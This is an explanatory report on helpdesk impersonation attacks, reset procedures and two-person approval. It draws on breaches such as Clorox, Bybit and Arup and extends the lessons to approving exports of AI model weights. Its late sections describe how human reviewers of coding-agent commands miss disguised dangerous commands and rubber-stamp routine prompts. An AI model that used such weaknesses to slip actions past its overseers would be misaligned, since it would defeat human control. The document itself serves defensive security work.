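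Some users will struggle with security keys at first. In the Google study, people who had chosen two-factor login completed 67% of requests for a security key, compared with 76% of phone prompts and 82% of text codes. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the most likely problem is that people didn't have their key with them.

Organizations that use security keys have to keep replacing lost ones. Twitter gave each employee a main key and a backup but still regarded replacement as an unsolved problem, according to InfoQ (2021). Losing a device is less likely to matter with synced passkeys, because a new phone can retrieve them from the owner's Apple or Google account. But their safety then depends partly on how well that personal account resists takeover, so device-bound keys are better for administrators. Other staff can usually replace a laptop or phone without calling the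 helpdesk if they have a passkey on both.

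## Verifying callers before resetting an account

Even if Nadia's firm uses security keys, Owen can remove a lost key from her account and register a new device. A stranger who persuades him to do this doesn't need to defeat the key, so Owen's approval can bypass every stronger control.

### Why personal details no longer prove identity

Helpdesks have traditionally asked callers for facts such as an employee number, a date of birth or a manager's name, but strangers can often supply them. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider collects personal information from social media, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases, and searches business websites to learn a person's role. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, advises helpdesks in *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) to reject any request that relies only on an employee ID, a social security number or a manager's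 name. Attackers who use the name ShinyHunters already have these details from earlier breaches.

People can change a leaked password but not their date of birth, so when one company leaks dates of birth, it weakens the checks at every other company that uses them to verify callers.

Personal questions, such as the name of a first pet, aren't much better. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) summarises older research in which acquaintances guessed the answer in 17% of attempts, and a fifth of users forgot their own answers within six months. An agent who insisted on perfect answers would turn away many genuine colleagues, so agents have a strong reason to be lenient.

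### Clorox, August 2023

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, alleges that its helpdesk contractor, Cognizant, did not make even these weak checks. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run the helpdesk for more than a decade. Clorox sued it in California in July 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives Clorox's account of the calls.

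On 11 August 2023 a caller posing as an employee asked a helpdesk agent for a new password for the company's login service. The agent told the caller to connect to the VPN first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then reported that MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls that day the caller got the agent to reset the MFA and login credentials again and change the phone number that received the employee's codes. The attacker used this account to learn about the network and choose a second target, an employee in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker obtained resets for the second employee's account, which had privileged access.

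Clorox included three partial transcripts in its suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). In one, the caller can't connect without a password, and the agent offers to provide it.

Clorox's own rules were not strong. From January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to an online verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and the account's username. A prepared caller would probably have known both, so an agent who followed the fallback rule might still have reset the account.

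A rule requiring agents to email the employee and the employee's manager after a password reset could have done more, but Clorox alleges that the agent never sent the emails. Either person could have raised the alarm within minutes, whereas Clorox says it took three hours to discover the intrusion. Clorox also says the helpdesk made six changes to one employee's login, apparently in a single day, which was another warning sign. Software could have counted the changes and blocked the third.

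Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, and has recovered $100 million from insurers. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of helpdesk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's internal security was inept. Both companies have a lot of money at stake, and both could be partly right. Careless resets would explain how the attacker got in, but they don't fully explain why Clorox had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing.

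In March 2026, a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in Clorox's suit against Cognizant but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The 2013 contract capped damages but made an exception for gross negligence. According to the law firm Hunton's note *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the court treated the handling of passwords and MFA as a critical security function rather than routine administration, and it declined to strike out the $380 million claim. The case was still at an early stage, and the ruling decided only that Clorox may try to prove its allegations.

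### Co-op and Marks & Spencer, April 2025

Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the British supermarket group Co-op, told MPs that attackers got an account reset by impersonating a colleague and correctly answering several security questions (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Because they answered correctly, stricter enforcement of the same questions would not have stopped them.

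The attackers began misusing the account about an hour after the reset, on 25 April. Security software blocked some of the activity and alerted staff within minutes, and the Co-op prevented the ransomware from running. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, which could help someone pass another helpdesk's identity checks. The company needed about two weeks to restore its systems.

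Marks & Spencer (M&S) has said less about its own breach, which began on 17 April. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee hearing that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person with that person's details. He said the point of entry also involved a third party. A call to a contracted helpdesk would fit this description, but Norman did not describe a call or name the third party.

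Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the M&S service desk until M&S appointed a new provider that summer, came under suspicion. According to Retail Gazette's *M&S ends IT contract* (2025), M&S said it had started looking for a provider in January, three months before the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tata Consultancy Services Refutes Losing M&S Contract After Cyber-Attack* reports that TCS denied losing the contract because of the attack. The change of supplier is therefore poor evidence of who was at fault.

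The financial harm is much better documented. M&S suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks, and its adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows that the lower figure includes £100 million of insurance money. Without that money, profit would have fallen by about £310 million, close to Norman's estimate of £300 million, though other things also changed during the year. M&S separately recorded another £131.3 million of incident costs.

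### A reset procedure

The procedure below follows Mandiant's advice for the call-back and the proof of identity. The delay and the limits on restored access draw on other sources.

1. Take the request. Owen writes down the caller's name, the account and what the caller has lost. He gives out no information.
2. End the call. Owen does this with every caller, however senior or familiar.
3. Ring the number on record. He takes it from the personnel system and never from the caller.
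4. Obtain independent proof. The employee shows an identity document on a live video call, or their manager approves the reset through a channel that Owen has verified.
5. Delay the reset for a fixed time.
6. Notify the account holder on every channel, both when the delay starts and when the reset is complete.
7. Limit what the restored account can do for the first few days.

#### The request and the call-back

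Scattered Spider's callers often ring a helpdesk first just to learn how it handles resets, so the procedure has to work even against someone who knows it. A stranger gains little from learning that the agent will call back on a number already on record. Agents should still log every request, including those that callers abandon, so the next agent can see that someone has already asked about the same account. The log is less useful if a contractor keeps it in a system that the firm's security team can't see.

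Ending the call stops the caller from arguing or inventing new reasons to hurry. Ringing back also defeats a faked caller ID, because the return call goes to the real Nadia. She will say she never rang, and the firm will know somebody is trying to take over her account.

Calling an employee back on their mobile number doesn't verify the caller if an attacker has transferred that number to another SIM card, as Scattered Spider has done. A mobile call-back is therefore weak evidence of identity when the request is to reset an administrator's account.

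Calling back the number on record also fails if someone has recently changed that number. If the Clorox allegations are accurate, the caller had the agent replace the employee's phone number, and any later call to the new number could have reached the attacker. Owen should use a number that has been on record for at least, say, a month, and treat a request to change a number as seriously as a request for a reset.

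The most common difficulty with calling an employee back is that the phone on file may not work. Nadia's, for example, was crushed by a forklift. Impostors often tell the same story and then offer another number, so the firm should collect a second number when it hires someone. For Nadia, the landline in the accounts office would do. If Owen at the helpdesk can't reach her on any number the firm already holds, she should go to his desk.

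#### Video, managers and visits in person

A call-back shows only that the person can answer a particular number. For stronger proof, Mandiant recommends a live video call in which the employee holds a government identity document next to their face. The agent checks that the face matches the document and that the name matches the company's record. Mandiant presents this as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk, and wants the manager's approval as well. Either the video call or the manager's approval may be enough for an ordinary account, but resetting an administrator's account should require both.

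A forged document that combines Nadia's name with the attacker's photograph would pass both comparisons in the video check, so Owen should also compare the face with a photograph that the firm took when it hired her. As another optional safeguard, Mandiant suggests emailing the manager a picture from the video call after the reset. Ruth would notice a stranger's face even if Owen, or an agent at a contractor, had never met Nadia.

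A manager's approval helps because the manager usually knows the employee and can find out what happened. It adds little if the attacker has already told the manager that the employee is locked out, because the manager would then be confirming the attacker's own story. The manager should speak to the employee directly before approving the reset. The helpdesk agent also has to look up the manager in the personnel system and telephone them, because the caller could name an accomplice, and a chat message could come from an account the attacker controls.

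Amft and colleagues found a similar flaw when they tested account recovery on websites. Two business websites asked the account owner to approve a user's reset, but the researchers were both owner and user, so they received both messages in one mailbox and approved their own request.

Checking identity in person avoids the risk of hijacked phone numbers and faked video, but it can take a lot of staff time. After an intrusion in 2024, all 28,000 Transport for London employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords, according to the National Crime Agency. If each visit took an hour, the total would be about 17 years of one person's working time. Visits are much more practical for a few administrators, or for employees who work in the same building as the helpdesk.

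#### Cloned voices and faces

Software that imitates a particular person's voice probably helps an attacker little on an ordinary helpdesk call. An agent at a large company has usually never heard the employee speak, so the caller only needs to sound confident and match the employee's record.

Voice cloning is more dangerous when the listener knows the person being imitated. Ruth might approve a reset because the caller sounds like Nadia, and in a small firm Owen might too. Neither should treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. Live video isn't proof either. Fraudsters deceived the engineering firm Arup by staging a video call with fake colleagues. An agent can ask the person on screen to turn their head or pass a hand in front of their face, but these tests will probably become less reliable as the software improves.

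Imitating Nadia perfectly doesn't let an attacker answer her phone. The agent should therefore call her back before the video call, and should never accept a convincing video in place of a successful call-back. For administrators, a second security key they registered earlier is better evidence of identity than anything the agent can see or hear.

#### The delay and the warning

Delaying a reset gives the real employee time to object before the attacker gets access. Three of the 71 websites in Amft and colleagues' study waited between three and 14 days before turning off MFA and sent several warnings to the owner's email address during that time.

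Nadia's firm can't leave her idle for a week. A delay of an hour or two might be enough for her account, and a full working day for an administrator's. The delay should count only her working hours, or a caller could ring at midnight and have access before she wakes up. An impostor will claim to have an urgent deadline, so if the firm allows exceptions to the delay, it should require an in-person visit.

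Without a warning, the delay is almost useless, because nobody who could object knows about the request. The warning should include a number that Nadia can call to cancel the reset. An email to her work account isn't enough, since she may be locked out and an attacker who gets in can delete it. Mandiant advises companies to log the deletion of security notices for this reason. Owen's system should also email her personal address, text her phone, alert any device where she is still logged in, and notify her manager. An attacker would then have to intercept all of these messages or give Nadia a false explanation for them, as the callers who offer to set up a passkey do.

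#### Limits on the restored account

Some attackers seek a password reset only to steal an employee's salary. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that Okta has tracked since August 2025. Its callers pose as employees to get password resets, then register their own second factor and change the employees' bank details in the payroll system.

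Diallo recommends that front-line agents not be able to reset passwords or second factors. After verifying a caller, they would issue a temporary access code instead. The company can make the code expire, refuse to issue one for administrators, require another login method alongside it, and restrict which devices and places it works from.

For Nadia, the code might last until the end of the day and work only on her company laptop. The firm could also block her account for three days from changing bank details or entering payments. An impostor who had got through every earlier step would then need her laptop too, and still couldn't redirect any money straight away. An impostor who got in could still read Nadia's email, learn about the firm and write to her colleagues in her name.

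#### Pressure to close tickets

These checks take longer than the six minutes Owen spent on Nadia's call. If his manager judges him by how many tickets he closes an hour, he will be tempted to skip the call-back for anyone who sounds genuine. He may also worry about annoying a director who really is locked out.

Written rules alone may not keep an agent from giving in to this pressure. Clorox says its service desk manager met weekly with Cognizant's managers about the rules, yet it alleges that the agent ignored the rules. A safer design would keep the reset function locked until the system has recorded a call to the listed number and received the second proof. Owen could then truthfully tell an impatient caller that he cannot go faster.

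Verifying callers adds a modest amount of work for a small firm. If 60 of the haulage firm's 300 employees needed a reset each year, and verification added 25 minutes to each reset, Owen would spend an extra 25 hours a year. The firm should not count that time against his targets, and should back him when he refuses a reset to someone who turns out to be a genuine director.

### Callers from suppliers

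Some attackers pose as support staff from an outside supplier rather than as employees. Mandiant has seen them persuade helpdesks to approve or install malicious applications. The targeted company has no personnel record for such a caller, so most of the reset procedure doesn't apply.

Mandiant's rule for these calls is stricter. The agent ends the call without giving any access or information, and contacts the supplier's account manager using details already on file. The agent acts on the request only after the account manager explicitly confirms it. The rule depends on an up-to-date contact list, because an agent who finds a number that no longer works may be tempted to use the one the caller left.

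### When "IT" rings an employee

Nadia can use the same method in reverse. If someone from "IT" calls about a problem with her account, she should hang up, without having to explain her suspicion, and call the helpdesk on the number printed on her staff badge or listed on the intranet. Mandiant likewise advises employees who are unsure about a caller to end the conversation and contact support through a known channel.

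Ringing the real helpdesk would have been a good defence at Twitter in 2020, because employees would probably have learned that no VPN repair was under way.

The call-back rule fails if the helpdesk takes 40 minutes to answer, because people will give up and deal with whoever is already on the line. It also fails if real IT staff ring employees and expect immediate cooperation. They should instead start by giving a ticket number and inviting the employee to ring back. An employee who rings back every week will find it much less awkward to hang up on an impostor.

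The rule is especially important after a breach, when many unfamiliar people are calling with urgent instructions. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider searches a victim's chat and email for discussion of the intrusion, and often joins the calls where staff plan their response. Its callers could know which accounts the company is about to reset and what IT is telling employees. Mandiant advises companies to remind their technology staff during an incident not to accept work instructions from colleagues by text message. Whoever runs a response call should also check every participant against a list and call back anyone they can't identify.

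### What is known about how well call-backs work

Mandiant advises that helpdesk agents never reset a password for a caller without first ringing back on a known number. This is expert opinion rather than a measured result, because the guidance gives no figures for how many impostors call-backs stop or how many genuine employees they delay. Incident responders know a lot about how attackers behave, but they are less able to measure a defence that works, because a company has little reason to hire them after a call-back has exposed an impostor.

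Amft and colleagues measured account recovery, but on websites and without telephone call-backs. In August and September 2022 they opened accounts on 71 sites and turned on MFA. A week later they tried to get back in without their second factor or backup codes, and where necessary told the site's support staff that they had lost their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts, lost 30, and never heard back about the other four.

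For 26 of the 37, access to the account's email was enough. Four sites restored access immediately without asking for anything. The researchers owned the accounts, but an intruder who controlled the mailbox could have made the same requests. Another 13 sites demanded identifying documents such as a government ID. The researchers refused to send any, so the study didn't test whether those sites would have spotted a forgery. The results are four years old, and the sites may have changed their procedures since.

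A company can get more relevant evidence by hiring testers to call its helpdesk. The testers should know the reset procedure and the personal details of the employee they impersonate, because real attackers often do. They should call different agents on different shifts, including any contractor's staff. In some tests, they should impersonate an employee whose phone number changed the week before. The company should also record how long genuine callers wait and how many the procedure wrongly turns away.

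A few failed attempts by testers would prove little about how often impostors succeed. If impostors succeeded on one call in ten, 30 independent test calls would still all fail about 4% of the time. Thirty straight failures are therefore reasonable evidence that the success rate is below 10%, but showing with similar confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300, and Owen would start to recognise the testers long before then. Five calls would probably be enough to show whether he rings callers back at all.

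## What carries over to approvers of privileged actions

Nadia approves her own logins and Owen resets accounts. Ruth, the finance manager, approves payments that other people request, and a manager who approves the export of an AI model's weights does much the same job. The studies of login prompts didn't test approvers like Ruth and this manager. We know about them from reasoning about how their task differs from approving a login, and from a few very large thefts.

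### Approving somebody else's request

Nadia can refuse an unexpected push prompt because she knows she isn't logging in. Ruth never starts the payments she approves, so not having started one is no reason to refuse it. To refuse a false request, she has to find something wrong with the payment or the person asking for it.

Ruth expects requests all day, which makes her more like the people in Jubur and colleagues' 2021 experiment, who expected a prompt and mostly approved the false ones, than the users behind Microsoft's 1% figure. But she also sees the payee, the amount and the invoice, and can usually take ten minutes to check them. The rate at which approvers in her position accept false requests could be higher or lower than 1%.

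Number matching loses most of its effectiveness when one person approves another's request. The payment system could show a number on Nadia's screen and make Ruth enter it, but Ruth can't see that screen, so Nadia would have to send her the number. An impostor using Nadia's account could send it just as easily. Staff logging in can refuse to enter a number that someone else supplies, but Ruth would have to enter one as normal procedure. The right number would keep Ruth from approving a different request by mistake and show that the sender can see the request, but not that the sender is Nadia or that the firm owes a tyre supplier £84,000.

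Security keys carry over better, though they solve only part of the problem. If Ruth has to use her key for each approval, a stranger who has only her password can't approve anything in her name. But her signature is evidence only that she agreed, and it is still valid if someone deceived her into agreeing.

Caps and alerts also work less well. If Ruth handles 20 requests a day, a cap of five would stop her work by mid-morning. She also refuses some genuine requests, perhaps because an invoice is missing, and approves them once Nadia has attached it. An approval after several refusals is suspicious at login but normal in an accounts department, so an attacker who resubmits a refused payment with a better explanation looks like a colleague correcting a mistake.

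Over 225 working days, Ruth would handle 4,500 requests. If one is fraudulent, she will have approved thousands of legitimate payments around it and may well have stopped reading the payee's details closely. This effect of routine is an inference.

Pretexting needs the least change to work against approvers. If an attacker used Nadia's real account to ask Ruth to hurry, the message would work much like those Scattered Spider already sends from inside its victims' systems.

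### The arithmetic of two approvals

A two-person rule should help, because an attacker has to deceive two people. To see how much, suppose ten people are allowed to approve a privileged action, any two approvals are enough, and each person has a 1% chance of approving a false request. The 1% figure comes from logins, so the results are illustrative and don't estimate any organisation's risk.

Call the chance of a wrong approval *p*. The chance that none of the ten approves is (1 − *p*)^10. The chance that exactly one does is 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9, since any of the ten could be that person. What remains is the chance of at least two approvals:

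1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9

If the attacker sends each person one request, and each person has a 1% chance of approving it, the chance of getting two approvals is about 0.4%. If the attacker sends each person 20 requests, each person's chance of approving at least one rises to 18% under the formula for repeated prompts, and the chance of getting two approvals rises to about 57%.

| People who may approve | Approvals needed | One request each | 20 requests each |
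|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

Firms let many people approve privileged actions so that somebody is always available, but when two approvals are required, a persistent attacker needs only the two most careless or distracted approvers. If each approver receives 20 requests, requiring any two of ten is weaker than requiring one named person. This comparison slightly understates the larger pool's security, because the attacker has to send 200 requests instead of 20 and any of the ten people could raise the alarm.

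The 57% figure also depends on an approval staying valid while the attacker keeps asking the other approvers. If each round is instead a new request, and both approvals must be for the same request, the chance of success is 0.4% per round, or about 8% over 20 rounds. In this example, binding the approvals to a single short-lived request removes most of the risk that repetition adds.

The results are sensitive to *p*. If *p* is 5%, the top of the plausible range from Cisco Talos's data on logins, one request to each of ten people would obtain two approvals 8.6% of the time. This fivefold increase in *p* raises the risk about twentyfold.

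### When one yes leads to another

All these figures rest on the assumption that approvers decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose the haulage firm's largest payments need approval from both Ruth and Imran, the operations director. If each wrongly approves 1% of false requests independently, both approve the same one 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that Imran sees Ruth's name on a request and assumes she has checked the invoice, so he approves half of the false requests that she approves. The risk for the pair is then 0.5%, 50 times as high, because Imran's approval step halves the risk instead of cutting it by 99%.

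An attacker who sends one request to each person in a pool of ten approvers has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one approval. If the attacker then goes back to one colleague and says that somebody has already approved, and this works half the time, the chance of getting both approvals is nearly 5%, compared with 0.4% if the approvers decide independently. The 50% is invented, and no study cited here measures how much a colleague's approval sways the next person.

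In at least one well-documented case, two people both had doubts about a request and still went along with it. Fraudsters posing as the French head office of the cinema company Pathé took €19.2 million from its Dutch arm in 2018, supposedly to finance the purchase of a company in Dubai. Von Sychowski (2018), in *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed*, traces the details to an Amsterdam court ruling. The managing director became suspicious and asked the finance director whether he found the request strange, according to Help Net Security's *BEC scammers stole €19m from film company Pathé*. The finance director told her to reply to the email and ask for confirmation from a senior manager in France. The fraudsters then sent an email in that manager's name. The finance director checked the signatures on the documents, and the company paid.

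Their extra check went to the fraudsters themselves. More payments followed until 28 March, when the real head office began asking questions, according to DutchNews' *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018). The Dutch publication Security Management reports that the finance director later challenged his dismissal, and that the judge thought it too strong to say he had ignored several warning signs. These accounts show that a second opinion adds little when both people rely on the same false source, though they don't establish that Pathé had a formal two-person rule.

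#### Two votes from one helpdesk

Two approvals can also come from a mistake by someone who isn't an approver. If Owen resets both Ruth's and Imran's accounts for a caller, the caller can log in as each of them and approve the same payment twice. Neither Ruth nor Imran gets a request that they could refuse. The payment system records two approvals, but the attacker only had to deceive Owen.

Suppose an impostor needs the helpdesk to reset two approvers' credentials and has a 10% chance of fooling an agent on each call. If different agents take the two calls and judge them independently, both resets succeed 1% of the time. If the same agent takes both calls and believes the second story whenever he believed the first, both succeed 10% of the time, so requiring a second approver adds no protection against this attack.

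A two-person rule depends on the procedure for resetting the approvers' accounts, because an attacker who gets both accounts reset could cast both votes. Clorox alleges that one helpdesk reset two accounts for an attacker, but the attacker wanted the second account for its privileges, so the use of two reset accounts as two votes is an inference from that case. A single call may be enough if it yields the account of a login administrator, who can reset both approvers' accounts.

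### Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had a stricter rule than the haulage firm, but its approvers still authorised what was then the largest recorded cryptocurrency theft. On 21 February 2025, staff were making a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, to a hot wallet, which stays connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) said that day that an attack had altered the transaction and masked the signing interface, sending more than $1.5 billion to an unidentified address. The transaction carried valid signatures from three of six authorised people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

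Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a website run by a supplier, Safe, and approved them with their signing keys. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers had changed the website's code to behave normally except when Bybit's signers moved money from the cold wallet. The page then displayed the planned transfer but sent a different instruction to be signed, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. After each signature, the page restored the original details, so the next signer most likely saw an ordinary request too.

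Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the security company CertiK, he said afterwards that the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked correct, but that he had not checked the data on his separate hardware signing device. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM said the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

CertiK treats this as neglect. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they point out that the data was in a form that is hard for people to understand. The one setting that should have looked odd had also appeared in a genuine Bybit transaction in January. Their view is more convincing, because most people will skip a check that requires them to interpret long strings of characters during a routine task.

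Each signature was valid only for the instruction that the signer's key had signed, so the cryptographic binding worked in the narrow sense. But the page showed a different instruction, and binding is of little use to approvers who can't see what they are signing.

Bybit is also the clearest case of correlated approvals. If six signers each wrongly approved 1% of requests independently, three or more would approve the same false request about once in 50,000 requests. At Bybit, one altered page misled all the signers at once. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that the signers probably relied on a single interface, with no second way to verify what they were signing. More signers viewing the same page would have added very little protection.

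#### Where the pretext came in

The key deception probably took place at the supplier 17 days earlier. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the attackers had compromised a developer's machine and used it to propose a "disguised malicious transaction". Bybit (2025) said in a press release that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of compromise in its own systems. According to the supplier's findings in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the developer had downloaded a malicious software project on 4 February, probably after social engineering. The attackers then hijacked login sessions that had already passed MFA. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they kept to the developer's normal working hours, which helped them stay unnoticed.

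None of these accounts describes anyone sending the signers repeated requests or telling them a false story. The signers were expecting a transfer and approved what looked like it. The Bybit case is strong evidence that one false display can deceive several approvers, but it tells us nothing about fatigue. It supports the point about pretexting only indirectly, because the person the attackers probably tricked could not approve Bybit's payments.

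### Arup, January 2024

The attackers in the Arup case targeted the person who could release the money. The Hong Kong government's official account, *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, doesn't name the company. By then, Arup, a British engineering firm, had confirmed that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post.

An employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message in the name of the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake. According to the government, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so nobody on the call could respond to him. They ended the meeting with an excuse and sent further instructions by instant message. Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five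 bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office.

Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. The group setting may have helped persuade him. A senior police officer told RTHK that people used to assume such scams would be one-to-one. Seeing several familiar people appear to accept a request could influence an approver much as Ruth's name on a payment influences Imran. However, the published accounts don't establish which part of the deception persuaded the employee.

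The fraudsters convinced him once, and he made all 15 transfers on that belief. In push fatigue, by contrast, attackers keep asking until the person gives in. If he believed the story behind the first eight transfers, he had no reason to reconsider it at the ninth, so the transfers were not independent chances to notice the fraud. Fifteen independent chances of 10% each would have given him about a 79% chance of noticing it before the end.

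In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that the fraudsters compromised none of the company's systems. A stronger login would not have helped, because the real employee was using his own account. Calling head office on a known number probably would have helped, since a conversation with head office eventually exposed the fraud.

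The case is less informative about two-person rules. The public accounts don't specify whether a second person at Arup had to approve the transfers, or what that person saw. The employee was also taking orders from apparent superiors, while Ruth countersigns requests from her own staff. People probably find it harder to question a chief financial officer than an accounts clerk, so the case applies best to approvers who are junior to the requester.

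It is hard to tell from this case how common such calls were. Hong Kong police had received only three deepfake cases by the end of May 2024, one of which concerned loan applications. Greig believes the crime happens more often than people realise. That could be true despite the low count if companies prefer not to report it.

### Repeated requests and weight exports

The closest published parallel to repeated prompts is the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, in October 2024. Any three of its 11 signers could approve a transaction, and the security company Halborn notes that the large pool gave the attackers more people to target. As at Bybit, the signers saw legitimate transaction details while their devices received different ones. Radiant's transactions sometimes failed in normal use, so failures didn't alarm anyone and the attackers could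 collect signatures without obviously disrupting the work. CertiK traces the attackers' access to a message in which they posed as a former contractor.

Radiant's signers, like the laboratory participants who blamed the system for extra prompts, had an innocent explanation for what they saw. Halborn's account, based on Radiant's own statement, suggests that approvers tolerate a repeated request when the earlier one seems to have failed, but it doesn't show that they give in to a request they have already refused. That part of the analogy with push fatigue is still an inference, as are the effect of routine and any acceptance rate taken from logins. By contrast, there are documented cases of false displays winning several approvals and of false stories keeping people paying.

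The thefts all involved money, so applying their lessons to AI model weights requires a further inference. If an engineer asks to copy a model's weights to another data centre, the approver might see a file name, a destination and a sentence of explanation. Ruth can compare a payment with an invoice, but a weight export may have no such document, and the destination address could mean as little to the approver as the transaction data meant to Bybit's signers. If exports are rare, the approver should be less likely to approve them out of habit and should have time to ring the engineer about each one. If engineers move weights between machines every day, the approver's position is closer to Ruth's, with a greater risk of approving out of habit and less time to check each request.

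A mistaken approval may also be harder to undo if it lets someone copy a file. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI reported that the thieves had already spread some of the assets across thousands of addresses, but it could still publish a list of those addresses and ask exchanges to block them. Nobody can block a copied file that way, and whoever holds it can make more copies.

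## Building an approval step for a privileged action

Leila, an engineer at a fictional AI company, needs to copy a one-terabyte file of model weights from the company's protected store to a new data centre in Leeds. Each such export needs approval from two of ten authorised people. Since the company cannot get a file back once it has been copied, it has to catch a false request before the copy is complete.

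### Published rules for access to weights

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that AI companies give nobody standing access to their most important systems. Employees would ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. By May 2025, Anthropic had automated this process for its own model weights. To get access, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and have a second person authorise the request when it is made. The access then expires automatically. The company was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

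The rule also appears in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with part of its footnote redacted for public safety. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August edition lists the rule among ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many exceptions remain.

Anthropic doesn't claim to stop nation-state attackers with novel methods or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers Leila and any colleague who can fill in the request form, however little they know about security.

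OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval as one of the access controls for unreleased model weights, but doesn't specify how many people must approve or what they see.

The most detailed public recommendations are in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. From the third level up, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they happen. The fourth level adds a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change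 overnight.

### Approval as a routine

None of these documents reports how often approvers accept a false request. The closest measurements come from coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who constantly approve requests stop paying close attention.

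Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this isn't an error rate. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone. It does show that the same kind of user will say no when there is something to think about.

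Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. People who click quickly may also have reached the later prompts more often, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the 86% miss rate is much closer to the laboratory results for push prompts that arrive during a login than to Microsoft's 1%. In both experiments, people expected to approve something.

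A second reviewer in that state adds little. If two people each independently missed 86.4% of false requests, about 75% would get past both. In the experiment, the testers did worst on the commands for which a second opinion would have been most useful. They caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed.

Anthropic reported in February that its own staff's review of agents' commands appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It attributed this to nearly all such reviews finding nothing malicious. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt.

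These results make it more likely that routine affects an approver like Ruth, which was only an inference earlier. They are also a reason to ask approvers rarely and to give them something they can read and check.

### The steps and their cost

The minutes below are rough estimates of working time for Leila's company, added up over everyone involved. They leave out waiting.

| Step | Choice | Working time |
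|---|---|---|
| 1. List the actions | Full exports, and changes to the approval system | 960 minutes, once |
| 2. Check the requester | Security key and company-managed laptop | 1 minute |
| 3. Fill in a fixed form | Destination, size, purpose and expiry | 5 minutes |
| 4. Read the queue | Two approvers, separately, at set times | 20 minutes |
| 5. Sign | Each approver signs the exact request | 2 minutes |
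| 6. Confirm by phone | One rings Leila, the other her manager | 20 minutes |
| 7. Cap requests | Three a week for each requester | None |
| 8. Delay and notify | 24 hours, with a notice to all ten approvers | 8 minutes |
| 9. Replace an approver's keys | Two other approvers, in person | 60 minutes each time |
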